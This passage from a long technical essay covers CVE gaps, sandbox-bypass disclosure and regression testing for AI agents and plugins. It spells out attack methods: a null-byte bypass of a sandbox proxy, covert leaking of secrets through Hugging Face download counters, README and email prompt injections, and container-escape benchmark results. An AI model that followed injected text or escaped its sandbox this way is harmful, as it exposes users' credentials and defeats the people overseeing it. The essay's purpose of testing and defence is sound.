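| GitHub | 34 | 8% |
| MITRE | 3 | 1% |

The article is a polemic about whether OpenClaw is the worst software ever released, but its count comes from a public tracker run by the security engineer Jerry Gamblin, so readers can check it. The total is weak evidence for the polemic because it depends heavily on how many people were looking and what tools they had. OpenClaw published 39 advisories on 17 April alone, and flyingpenguin infers from the account names in the credits that they came from one person with an automated tool. Gamblin added the fixed versions to his tracker after researchers pointed out that readers could mistake the number of advisories for the number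 of unpatched flaws.

In May, GitHub's central Advisory Database held 113 advisories for OpenClaw, 74 of which still had no CVE. The database was incomplete, since OpenClaw's own page had listed 255 advisories two months earlier.

### What CVE-keyed tools miss

Companies usually look for vulnerabilities with scanners, patch managers, compliance software and tools that list every component in a program. Gooding explains that most of these are built around CVE. If an advisory has no CVE, a tool built this way reports no finding, just as it would for a machine that didn't have the vulnerability.

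GitHub's Dependabot service warns developers when their project depends on a vulnerable package, but only about advisories that GitHub's staff have reviewed. Gooding cites a 2024 study from the University of California, Irvine, which found more than 213,000 unreviewed advisories and fewer than six reviews a day. At that rate, the backlog would take about 95 years to clear. The backlog matters less for a plugin like notes-export, because GitHub copies most of the unreviewed advisories automatically from the US National Vulnerability Database, and those already have CVEs.

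Malicious plugins are a bigger problem for CVE searches. The 341 skills that Koi found on ClawHub can't have CVEs, because a program built to steal has no vulnerability to report, so a company that searches only by CVE would find none of them. A scanner may also miss a plugin that a user has copied into a folder, and then even a perfect record raises no alert. OpenClaw's flaws can also be hard to find because it was previously called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, and databases may list them under any of the three names.

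Alexandre Dulaunoy, who leads security research at the Luxembourg response team CIRCL, asks why anyone needs a CVE when a documented GitHub advisory already exists. He would give up on one central list and treat many sources as equals. Bressers agrees that the field may be moving that way and says the more mature security teams already use other identifiers. But he also sees many organisations ignore anything without a CVE. As long as they do, a maintainer who doesn't request one leaves those organisations uninformed.

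### From an identifier to a deadline

OpenAI's agents exploited CVE-2026-66384, a container image flaw in Artifactory. Intruder's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026) gives it a medium severity of 5.3, partly because the attacker needs an account and particular repository settings. A company that patches the highest-scoring flaws first could have left it unpatched for months.

On 27 August 2026 CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists only flaws that have a CVE and that attackers have used. Federal agencies had until 10 September to address it. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws*, reports that they had until 30 August to address two others added at the same time. One was the Linux kernel flaw that OpenAI's agents had used on 19 July to take over the machine running Artifactory.

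Paganini attributes the deadlines to CISA's 2021 directive, but the catalogue entry cites a newer one, Binding Operational Directive 26-04. CISA (2026) issued it on 10 June to get high-risk flaws fixed faster and let agencies put off the rest. Priority now depends on whether the system is exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate its use, and how much control they gain. SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-66384* reports that CISA judged this attack impossible to automate and its technical impact partial, which probably explains the longer deadline.

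The same assessment lists exploitation as "none", although a catalogue entry next to it confirms that the flaw has been exploited. CISA may have made the assessment before it learned of the attacks. A tool that reads only the exploitation field would rank the flaw too low.

The entry also refers agencies to CISA's forensic triage requirements, which in certain cases require them to check whether an intruder got in before the patch. The notes-export advisory puts this step first. The agencies' deadline came 63 days after the agents' first known use of the flaw, so a patch alone could have come far too late.

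The directive binds only civilian executive-branch agencies. It doesn't apply to their contractors, although *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that CISA has told agencies to review their contracts. Other organisations can use the catalogue to set their own priorities. Tenable, which sells scanning software, expects organisations that still rank flaws by CVSS score to have the most catching up to do. A flaw can't enter the catalogue if it has only a GitHub advisory or if its developer fixes it without announcing it, however many attackers use it.

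### Whether every fixed sandbox bypass needs a notice

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic fixed a flaw in Claude Code's sandbox without an advisory or a CVE. Xakep, a Russian technology magazine, reports both sides of the dispute that followed. The sandbox sends outgoing connections through a local proxy that checks each destination against a list of permitted domains. The researcher Aonan Guan found that an attacker could bypass this check with a null byte, a character that many programs treat as the end of a string. If the list permitted any address ending in `.google.com`, an attacker could request a name made of their own domain, a null byte and then `.google.com`. The proxy checked the ending and approved the request, but the operating system stopped reading at the null byte and connected to the attacker's domain.

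According to Guan, the flaw had been there since the sandbox's public release in October 2025 and lasted about five and a half months, until Claude Code 2.1.90. Anthropic replied that it had found and fixed the flaw before he reported it. It put the fix in the public repository of sandbox-runtime, the library behind the sandbox, on 27 March, and included it in Claude Code 2.1.88 on 31 March. Guan's complaint is mainly that nobody told the users. His case can be set out as an argument for a general rule:

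1. A sandbox bypass crosses a limit that the developer promised to enforce, so it is a vulnerability.
2. Until the fix, some users let the agent handle secrets and strangers' text together because they trusted the sandbox.
3. The fix stops future thefts. It can't recall a key that an attacker has already copied, and the user has to revoke that key.
4. Users can't respond to a flaw they have never heard of, and a company's tools can't find one without an identifier.
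5. A notice and an identifier cost the developer little compared with the harm they can prevent.

The developer should therefore publish a notice and obtain an identifier for every sandbox bypass it fixes.

A sandbox bypass may not warrant a CVE if the developer finds it before release. No user has relied on the broken sandbox, and the CVE rules advise against assigning identifiers to products that were never publicly available. In released software, it is hard to deny that a bypass is a vulnerability. Guan observes that people without a sandbox know they have no protection, while people with a broken one believe they are safe.

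Defenders of quiet fixes have stronger answers to the claims about harm and cost. If the developer finds the flaw itself and sees no sign of an attack, the stolen key is hypothetical. Automatic updates bring the fix to most users within days, without any action from them. Attackers can also learn from a notice what to try on installations that have not updated. An operator who has received 400 OpenClaw records is unlikely to read the next one carefully, so a developer might reasonably save notices for flaws that require action.

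Secrecy offered little protection from attackers in this case because the fix was in a public repository four days before its release. An attacker could study it there, while most users would never look. Automatic updates also miss build servers where an operator has pinned the version. Those servers matter because Guan had earlier shown that strangers' comments and code changes could take over agents in GitHub workflows. An attacker who combined such an injection with the null byte could have sent out access tokens and cloud credentials. A lack of evidence is not very reassuring, since the proxy had approved each connection as one to a permitted domain and any record of it would probably look normal.

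The best reason for restraint is that people have limited attention, but that favors short notices with honest severity ratings over silence. A paragraph in the release notes would have been enough for most users, and it could also have settled which version was the first safe one. Guan says 2.1.90 and Anthropic says 2.1.88, so someone who ran 2.1.88 for a week can't tell from these statements whether to replace their keys. A CVE record would have required the developer to identify what was affected, and should have listed the fixed version.

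The CVE rules recommend disclosure when a flaw could cause significant harm or when others need to assess their risk. This flaw appears to meet both conditions, but the rule is only a recommendation, and Anthropic was free to disagree with it. Now that the flaw is public, Guan or anyone else can request an identifier. If the responsible CNA declines, the Root has to decide.

An earlier bypass did get an identifier, CVE-2025-66479, but Guan objects to that one as well. He says the flaw made a setting meant to block all outgoing traffic allow all of it. The record was filed against sandbox-runtime rather than Claude Code, which is correct under the rules because products that share the faulty code get only one identifier. But a person who installed Claude Code may never have heard of the library inside it, and a scanner that lists only installed applications won't find it either. The rules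 also let those products share one record, so Anthropic could have had Claude Code listed there too and cited the identifier in Claude Code's release notes.

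## Regression tests for the code around the model

A regression test is an automated test that fails if a fixed flaw returns. The CVE records for notes-export list 1.3.2 and 4.2.1 as the fixed versions, but a later change could reintroduce the flaw. For example, a maintainer who tidies the path code a year from now could delete the line that resolves links, and ordinary exports would still work.

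Ana's script, which created the link and called the export, was only a proof of concept. It showed that the attack worked on 1.3.1, but someone had to check the settings file for the result, and the script did real damage on a vulnerable machine. A scanner rule typically checks only the version number, so it would clear a release numbered 1.4.0 even if the fault had come back. Penetration testers search for unreported flaws and may find one that no existing test covers, but they leave after a week or two and the code keeps changing.

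### Testing without a model

In the attack on Ana, the model made one tool call to export some text to `notes/latest.md`. A test can make the same call directly, as Ana did in her trial before restarting, and usually finishes within a second.

Dehghantanha recommends judging such tests by unambiguous evidence, such as a comparison of the file system before and after or a record of network connections. The tests should never rely on the system's own report of whether it passed. If notes-export writes the file and then returns "refused", only a check for the file will reveal the write.

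The security company Cymulate found two real flaws of this kind in a plugin that gives agents file access. One is the link fault from notes-export. The other is a check that accepts any path beginning with the permitted folder's name, so permission for `/tmp/allowed` also opens `/tmp/allowed-private`. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) identifies the plugin as the Filesystem server from the Model Context Protocol's reference implementations and lists 0.6.4 and 2025.7.01 as the fixed versions. A test for either flaw needs a folder and one tool call.

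Tests for some flaws must include a model. For example, whether an agent obeys a hostile README depends on the model, and testing it takes repeated runs.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects. It found that most quality checks cover basic functions and restrict risky actions, while tests of boundaries, hostile input and failures across several tool calls are rare. In 153 of the projects, file access gave the agent a possible way out of its workspace, and 107 of those had some visible form of sandboxing. The study covered only public repositories, so it would have missed any security tests that a project keeps private.

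### From an attack to a test

Converting an attack into a test takes six steps.

1. Reduce the attack to its smallest form. Remove one part at a time and check that the rest still works. For notes-export, this leaves a folder, a link that leads out of it and one export.
2. Replace the harmful effect with a harmless one. The link leads to a marker file in a temporary folder instead of the host's settings. If the attack steals a secret, plant a canary, an invented secret that exists nowhere else, and look for it where it should not be.
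3. State the broken rule as a condition. "The settings file is unchanged" protects one file, while "no file outside the workspace has changed" is the rule that the plugin broke.
4. Run the test on the old version and the new one. It has to fail on 1.3.1 and pass on 1.3.2.
5. Add variants of the same class of flaw.
6. Run the tests on every change to the code, and block the change if one fails.

*Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) uses canaries and known payloads in its tests, so the outcome depends on the control and not on how well the attack is crafted. However, these tests show only whether a control works at the most basic level.

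The fourth step is easy to skip. A test that passes on both the vulnerable and fixed versions has usually missed the fault, perhaps because the export failed for another reason, such as a missing folder. A plugin that refuses every export would also pass the test. *Harness Matters* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use web browsers, addresses this problem by pairing attacks with ordinary tasks, so that an agent too weak to do anything doesn't count as secure. The notes-export tests also need a check that a normal export still arrives.

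The maintainer can borrow test variants from others. Glama's *Security Regression Tests*, a test file from an open-source plugin, covers links to parent folders, absolute paths and other links, as well as links that form a loop. Cymulate's other finding adds a variant in which a folder's path begins with the same characters as the workspace's. If Ana's workspace is `/home/ana/demo`, a check that compares only the opening characters would also accept `/home/ana/demo-private`, even after resolving links. If version 1.3.2 still used that check, the test for this variant would fail before the release.

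For tests that involve a model, Dehghantanha suggests blocking any change that raises the rate of unsafe actions by more than two percentage points. Tests without a model can block a change after a single failure, because their results don't vary by chance.

### Three tests for notes-export

These tests are invented, like the rest of the example, and written in pseudocode. The plugin test belongs to the maintainer:

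```
test "an export cannot follow a link out of the workspace":
    workspace = new temporary folder
    outside   = new temporary folder
    write "unchanged" to outside/marker.txt
    create link: workspace/latest.md -> outside/marker.txt

    call notes-export with path "latest.md" and text "changed"

    require: outside/marker.txt contains "unchanged"
```

The settings test belongs to the host's developer:

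```
test "a plugin cannot write to the settings file":
    host = test host with approval prompts on and no model
    install careless-plugin, which writes to any path it receives
    before = contents of the settings file

    host runs careless-plugin with the path of the settings file
        and a valid settings text that turns prompts off

    require: contents of the settings file == before
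    restart host
    require: the command "make setup" still needs approval
```

The careless plugin exists only for this test. If the developer used notes-export 1.3.2 instead, the plugin would reject the write, and the test would pass even on the unprotected host 4.2.0.

The permission rule covers every tool:

```
rule "no tool call changes what any tool may do":
    for every tool that the host offers,
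    every file from which the host loads permissions,
    and every route in [direct path, link, link to a link,
                        path with "..", different capitals]:

        host   = fresh test host that refuses every approval prompt
        before = contents of all permission files
        host runs the tool, aimed at the file by that route,
            with generated text
        require: contents of all permission files == before
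```

The test host refuses approval prompts because a user may knowingly approve a permission change, and the rule forbids only changes that nobody approved. The test gets its lists of tools and permission files from the host itself, so it covers new plugins and settings files automatically.

This is a property-based test, in which the developer states a rule that must hold for every input and a program generates inputs that might break it. Such programs usually shorten a failing input automatically, and the developer can keep the short version as an ordinary test. With 10 tools, 3 permission files and 5 routes, there are 150 combinations, few enough to test them all. If the program drew 1,000 cases at random instead, it would have a (149/150)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.12%, chance of missing any particular combination. Random generation is more useful for the text and the other arguments, which have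 too many possible values to list. The program should save its random seed so that a developer can repeat a failure exactly.

### After a rewrite of the plugin

Suppose the maintainer rewrites notes-export as version 2.0, renames its tool to `save-note` and lets the link fault back in. The results depend on the host:

| Host | Plugin test | Settings test | Permission rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2.1, which protects the settings file | Cannot run | Passes | Passes |
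| A later version that has lost this protection | Cannot run | Fails | Fails |
| A later version that keeps approvals in a new, unprotected file | Cannot run | Passes | Fails |

The plugin test cannot run because the tool it calls no longer exists. The project should count a test that cannot run as a failure, or someone in a hurry will delete it as out of date. The settings test misses the new file because it checks only the old one. Only the permission rule catches the privilege escalation on both hosts where an attacker could achieve it.

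On host 4.2.1 the approval settings are safe, so both host tests correctly pass. But `save-note` can still overwrite Ana's other files, and none of the three tests detects this. The maintainer could update the plugin test to call the new tool. The host's developer could also add a second general rule that no tool may change a file outside the workspace without approval, which would catch the fault whatever the tool's name.

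### Secrecy, isolation and operating systems

A good regression test also shows clearly how to carry out the attack. In the invented joint release, the maintainer therefore keeps the plugin test in a private copy of the repository until day 16, when the full account comes out. Until then, the project's public checks don't include the test, so the maintainer has to run it by hand before each release.

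When one of these tests fails, the attack has worked. The marker file makes the expected result harmless, but a mistake in the test could still point the link at a real file. Running the tests in a disposable virtual machine with no credentials and no network is safer. An ordinary virtual machine is enough, because the tests make fixed calls and don't search for ways to escape it.

A project should run its tests on every operating system it supports, because links and file names can behave differently on each. Windows may not let an ordinary account create a symbolic link unless the user has turned on a developer setting. Glama's *Security Test Summary*, which lists another plugin's tests, counts 129 cases that involve links and mentions a helper that checks whether the machine supports them. If a helper like this skips the link tests on Windows, the run reports no failure even though those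 tests never ran. Attackers on Windows can often still use a junction, a type of folder link that ordinary accounts can create. The project should therefore treat a skipped security test as a failure until someone has approved the exception. File names need testing on each system too, because Windows and macOS usually treat `.Agent/Settings.json` and `.agent/settings.json` as the same file, while Linux usually does not.

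### The test as a condition for re-listing

The same fault tends to appear in other plugins. OSV's *CVE-2025-67364* (2026) describes a flaw in fast-filesystem-mcp 3.4.0, another file-access plugin that also checked paths without resolving links. Its record appeared six months after the one for the Filesystem server. The Filesystem server's test would have caught the flaw with only the tool name changed.

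When a maintainer wants to list a withdrawn plugin again, the registry can run the shared tests on the corrected version and admit it only if they pass. MCP Security Standard's *MCP-FS-02*, a draft standard for file-access plugins, could serve as a model for this condition. It calls for code that resolves links, a check of the resolved path, and a test that the plugin rejects a link to the system's password file. But the suggested test only covers reading through the link. Notes-export only writes, so the registry would have to add a test for writing.

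The registry should run the tests itself, because a maintainer could submit an old result. This adds little work for a volunteer. The tests are weak evidence about a plugin whose author means harm, since the plugin can detect the test environment and behave harmlessly there.

### Claude Code Action and the moving line

A regression test guards against the return of a known flaw, but critics can fairly object that attackers move on to other flaws. The best evidence for this objection is Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent inside a project's GitHub workflows to respond to bug reports and code changes that may come from strangers.

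Meged, one of the people who found the Gemini CLI flaw, reported flaws in Claude Code over several rounds. At first, the agent could run a few approved Git commands, one of which had an option that started another program. After Anthropic closed this route, Meged found that Claude Code automatically approved a long list of read-only commands but confined only a shorter list of them to the workspace. The command `cat`, which prints a file, was on both lists, but `tac`, which prints a file's lines in reverse order, was only on the longer one, so it could read files anywhere on the machine.

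After Anthropic closed the channel Meged had used to publish the results, he leaked secrets through Hugging Face's download counters. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) confirms the mechanism. Claude Code could fetch pages from Hugging Face, where the attacker had set up repositories, and each fetch of a certain file counted as a public download. The agent could therefore encode a secret in the download counts by choosing which repositories to fetch from. Anthropic fixed this in Claude Code 2.1.163. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the company issued several patches before it assigned the CVE.

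Meged told Help Net Security that the fixes weren't inadequate or lazy, but that each one showed him where to look next. A regression test for each vulnerability would have passed after Anthropic's fix, but an attacker could still have reached the secrets.

The check on trusted websites had failed once before. According to OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026), published in February, Claude Code compared only the first characters of an address, so it could automatically send requests to an attacker's domain. The natural test for that flaw tries a look-alike domain and checks that Claude Code refuses it. That test would not have caught the June problem, because Hugging Face was on the trusted list.

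Other researchers found different attacks. Microsoft (2026) used the agent's file-reading tool to reach sensitive files on the machine that runs the workflow. GMO Flatt Security got untrusted text into a workflow meant only for trusted input. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* explains that registering a bot was enough to pass the permission check, and that Anthropic fixed this within four days. Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes how a collaborator without permission to start the agent could wait for a maintainer to start it and then insert new text. These faults are all in code around the model, so developers can write tests for them, but nobody could have written those tests from the earlier reports alone.

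### What SandboxEscapeBench measures

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) presents SandboxEscapeBench, a ready-made collection of known sandbox weaknesses developed at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. In each of its 18 tasks, a model has a command line inside a container, a common and fairly light form of sandbox, and has to read a file named `/flag.txt` outside the container. Each container has one deliberate weakness. Four tasks involve the software that manages groups of containers, eight involve the software and settings that start a container, and six involve the operating system's kernel.

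The container runs inside a virtual machine that holds the flag, so a model that escapes the container is still in an outer sandbox. The text of the flag is the only proof of success. Models found four ways out that the researchers had not planned, including default passwords in the outer machine. The researchers discovered these routes by reading the records of successful runs, then closed them. Similarly, a regression test may fail on the old version because of a fault other than the one it is meant to cover.

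In the first round, each model made five attempts at every task. GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its runs. On tasks of middle difficulty, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each escaped in 40% of runs, and no model solved any task in the two hardest groups. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, later escaped at least once in every task. It was allowed 40 times as much text per attempt, so the comparison is uneven. However, the sandbox had stopped responding in all of the model's 14 failed runs.

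These results measure the models, because the benchmark's sandboxes contain deliberate weaknesses. A low score for one model doesn't mean a sandbox is safe, since a better model may arrive within months. A firmer test is to use the reference scripts that Marchand and colleagues wrote to show that each task is solvable. The scripts run without a model, and developers can adapt them to their own sandbox, where all 18 should fail. That result would mean the sandbox lacks those 18 known weaknesses. It could still have unknown flaws, and the benchmark doesn't cover escapes from a virtual machine.

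That omission matters for anyone who relies on a virtual machine as the outer layer. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that an AI agent told to escape from a virtual machine did so three times by the firm's count, succeeding again after each round of updates. Fixed tests also become outdated. The reviewers of *Harness Matters* criticized its attacks for this reason, expecting the benchmark to fall behind as newer and stronger attacks appeared.

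### What general rules add

Testing general rules answers part of the objection, because it can catch flaws that nobody has reported yet. With the two command lists in Claude Code, for example, a test that `cat` can't read outside the workspace would have passed. Running the same test on every automatically approved command would have failed at `tac` before Meged investigated.

Crosley (2026) makes a similar case from two flaws in the dialog where Claude Code users decide whether to trust a folder. The CVEs for these flaws appeared 37 days apart. He argues that one rule covers both: the program must not interpret anything in a folder until the user has trusted it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* takes the same approach to an agent's memory, and one of its tests checks whether arbitrary tool calls can write directly to that memory.

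A test that loops over every route to a restricted action is the natural defence against gaps in a rule, but someone has to know that each route exists. Dai and colleagues found that 152 of their 157 projects offer several routes to similar powers, so a control on one may not cover another. Gemini CLI, for instance, can reach files through the shell, its own file tools and MCP servers. *It Escaped Three Times* (2026), a newsletter from the security vendor Pixee, reports that Manifold Security found coding agents that ran commands hidden in a repository's Git settings. When Manifold tested them again on 1 September, one path in Claude Code had been closed but another was still open.

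Writing the generators used to take specialists, so small projects had a good reason to do without them. That reason is weakening, if Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) is typical. A fuzzing lab feeds generated input to a program, here the compression library zlib, and looks for failures. A maintainer still has to decide which rule the generated cases should check, and that depends on what the developer has promised. If a developer says that reading files outside the workspace is outside its threat model, as Anthropic first did according to Meged, it has no reason to write a test for it.

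The download counter case is harder to test because every request went to a permitted site and looked harmless. The secret was encoded in the model's choice of which page to fetch, so no test of a single call would detect it. An agent can't leak a secret it cannot read, so a developer can instead test for that access by placing a canary among the workflow's secrets, running every tool that needs no approval, and checking that the canary appears in none of the results.

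## Regression tests for the model's behaviour

The tests for notes-export make the harmful tool call themselves, so their results are the same whichever model the host runs. They leave out the first half of Ana's incident, when the model read a stranger's README and followed its instructions. That gap matters little for this attack once the path check and the settings file are sound, but it matters much more when the attacker wants something the agent is allowed to do. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which the user asked the company's browser agent for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email made it send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead. The agent had permission to send mail, so no path check or sandbox would have stopped it. Apart from an approval prompt, the only protection was the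 model's judgement, which a developer can measure only by running the model.

### Why one run settles nothing

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into 13 models. The researchers later reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, and many failed against the same model they had worked on before. A model's output varies from run to run, so a developer who replays an incident once and sees the model behave well may see it misbehave on another run.

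The attack success rate is the share of repeated runs in which an attack reaches its goal. If the model follows the README in 3 runs out of 60, the rate is 5%. Interpreting the rate requires knowing which attacks and runs it includes. In the competition, 0.5% of all attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, including clumsy ones, succeeded. When the researchers ran only attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model, the rate was 2.5%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 8.5% and 45%.

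Published attack success rates can also be hard to reconcile. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports a success rate of about 5% against GPT-5, and a 30% rate of at least one success in four attempts. With a 5% chance per attempt, the rate for four attempts would be at most 20%, so the two numbers probably describe different variants of the attack. For a regression test, the useful rate comes from running one recorded attack repeatedly on one fixed version of the model and host.

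### From a log to a repeatable test

The host's developer can turn Ana's invented incident into a test in five steps:

1. Restore the context. The audit log and its text store supply the host's instructions, the list of tools, Ana's request and everything else in the prompt before the README. The developer copies these texts before the store deletes them, and removes personal data.
2. Replace live services with stand-ins. A false notes-export accepts the same arguments as the real one, records them, returns "ok" and writes nothing.
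3. Plant the hostile README where the model originally met it, as the result of a file-reading call.
4. Let the model continue, and score the calls that reach the stand-ins.
5. Run a harmless version of the same task, with an ordinary README and a request to export a short summary.

The test should keep Ana's request as vague as it was, because a more precise instruction would make the test easier to pass. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) sorted tasks by how much the user left to outside content. With GPT-4o-mini behind a filter called PIGuard, its attacks succeeded in 54.2% of cases where the user left the choice of action to that content, and in 17.3% where the request specified everything. "Set up this project" leaves most of the choices to the README.

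Dziemian and colleagues built their scenarios in much the same way, with a ready-made conversation and one slot for the attacker's text. One weakness of a recorded conversation is that its earlier steps come from the old model. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had each tested model generate those steps afresh until its tool calls matched a reference sequence. If a new model never opens the README, the developer should record that separately, because a replay that includes the file anyway tests a situation that may no longer arise.

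As in the code tests, the score can't depend on the system's own report. In one competition scenario, the injected text told an email assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack succeeded, the user saw an ordinary-looking summary. In most scenarios, software checked the result by comparing the agent's tool calls with the forbidden one. Using a second model as the judge is riskier, since *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks can fool such judges too.

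The notes-export test should score the model's tool call. If it checked the settings file with the corrected plugin installed, every model would pass, because the plugin would refuse the write. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise recommends judging a release by signals from the process as well as by its outcome. Kurakin and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the call's arguments match the attacker's almost exactly. That suits a benchmark, but a release test should also count it as a successful attack when the model rewords the settings text and the new text still turns approval prompts off.

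The harmless version of a test catches a model or filter that passes by refusing everything. In tests by Ma and colleagues, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on every model, but it also cut the completion rate for ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half.

As with a code test, the developer first runs the test on the old model, where the attack should sometimes work. If the attack works in 2 of 300 runs on the old model, no successful attacks in 300 runs on the new one is weak evidence of improvement, because an unchanged model would produce that result about 13% of the time.

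### How many runs are enough

If an attack works with probability *p* in each run, the chance that it fails in all *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an attack that works 5% of the time, this chance first drops below 5% at 59 runs (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%), so the developer needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once.

The same formula gives an upper bound when the attack never works. For 100 clean runs, setting (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of 2.95%, so the 95% upper bound on the attack's success rate is about 3%. If the true rate were higher than that, 100 clean runs would occur less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same bound. Showing that the rate is below 1% at the same confidence level takes 299 clean runs, because 299 is the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05.

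An attack that succeeds 1% of the time is still useful to an attacker. If 100 people open the hostile repository, the chance that at least one agent follows the README is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

These figures assume that runs are independent, so once the rate is known, the result of one run doesn't help predict the result of another. If the developer turns off the randomness in the model's output, 299 runs may amount to little more than one run repeated. Testing variants of the attack causes a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the developer writes 30 versions of the README and runs each 10 times. Some wordings will work far better than others, so runs of the same wording tend to agree. A common approximation divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per wording and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With an assumed correlation of 0.3, the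 300 runs are equivalent to 300 / 3.7, or about 81, independent runs. If all 300 are clean, the upper bound is about 3.6% instead of 1%.

Successful attacks can cluster strongly. In the competition, one template, which told the model that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, produced 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. A test suite without that wording would have missed all 63. For the same number of runs, a suite gives better coverage if it uses more wordings and repeats each one fewer times. The correlation between successes has to be estimated from an older model on which some attacks worked, because a result with no successes contains no information about it.

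### A release gate

If the host's developer wants to block any model that follows the README in 1% of runs or more, they can require 299 clean runs, but this also blocks many models with lower rates. The table compares this rule with two that use more runs and allow the model to follow the README once or twice. All three rules pass a model with a rate of exactly 1% about 5% of the time.

| Attack runs | Successes allowed | Model with a rate of 0.1% blocked | Model with a rate of 0.3% blocked |
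|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 26% | 59% |
| 473 | 1 | 8% | 41% |
| 628 | 2 | 3% | 29% |

The third rule is worth the extra runs because a false alarm can take up a day of an engineer's time. The developer adds 100 runs of the harmless task and requires at least 95 completions. A model that normally completes 98% of these runs fails this requirement about 1.5% of the time.

At an assumed 10 cents and 30 seconds a run, the 728 runs cost about $73 and take six hours in sequence, or 18 minutes with 20 running at once. Testing for 20 such incidents costs about $1,460 per release and makes a false alarm more likely. Even if the true rate is 0.1% for every attack, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the 20 attack tests fails.

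Allowing a failed attack test to be repeated once, with 628 fresh runs, reduces that 41% to about 1%, but it also gives a model with a true rate of 1% nearly a 10% chance of passing any one test. This trade-off is reasonable if the developer sets the limit of one repeat in advance, because repeating a test until it passes would make the gate worthless.

Dehghantanha suggests limiting any rise in unsafe actions to two percentage points, which takes about as much testing to enforce. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 3%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, requires roughly 600 runs of each version.

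### Attackers who adapt

These calculations cover only attacks the developer already has. An attacker who sees one README fail will write another, so critics argue that a low success rate for old attacks is almost no evidence of security.

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published the best-known evidence in October 2025. They adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden answers). Most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. An automated attacker proposes a text, scores the result and uses the most promising attempts to write the next. The researchers ran this loop with gradients from inside the model, with reinforcement learning, and with a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts. They also held a contest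 with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

These attacks succeeded against most of the defences more than 90% of the time. On a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

This was a deliberately harsh test. The attackers had large computing budgets and, against filters, could see the filter's confidence score. Ma and colleagues used a much weaker attacker in June 2026. It learned only whether each attempt had worked, and it had six rounds to improve. Fixed attacks still gave too favourable a picture:

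| Study | Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Spotlighting, which marks off trusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Nasr and colleagues | MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on attacks | 2% | 96% |
| Ma and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | PIGuard, a filter | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Ma and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | DataFilter, a filter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Ma and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | ProtectAI, a filter | 7.2% | 15.4% |

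The results depend heavily on the model. PIGuard let through only 4.6% of the adaptive attacks when it protected Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested a small open model and found that defences that let through few fixed attacks still let through up to 50.0% of adaptive ones.

In Ma and colleagues' tests, the defences that withstood attacks best limit what the agent may do, regardless of the text it reads. Progent restricts the agent's tool calls to a policy, and CaMeL and ROPE track where each piece of data came from. Progent and ROPE reduced ordinary task completion by at most seven percentage points, while CaMeL usually reduced it more than any other defence. These results give host developers a reason to spend money on the code around the model before paying for thousands more model runs.

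Models had improved by November 2026, when Kurakin and colleagues noted that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fell for fewer than 1% of the attacks left over from the public competition. They also had 16 cooperating agents attack models in 100 new scenarios, with up to 320 attempts at each. When the agents ran on weaker Gemini models, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack for the first 150 attempts. When they ran on Argon itself, it resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 attempts and in 66% after all 320. Its perfect score therefore depended on the attackers being weaker. These rates don't apply to a finished product, because the tests ran without Google's protections outside the model and used harmless tool calls as the attacker's goals.

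The critics are right that passing a fixed suite doesn't show that an agent resists prompt injection, and a developer who advertises its score as if it did misleads customers. A failure is still informative. Anyone can copy a public attack, and a release that is vulnerable to one the previous release resisted has become worse in a way that customers will notice. The gate exists to catch these regressions, and developers need another kind of test alongside it.

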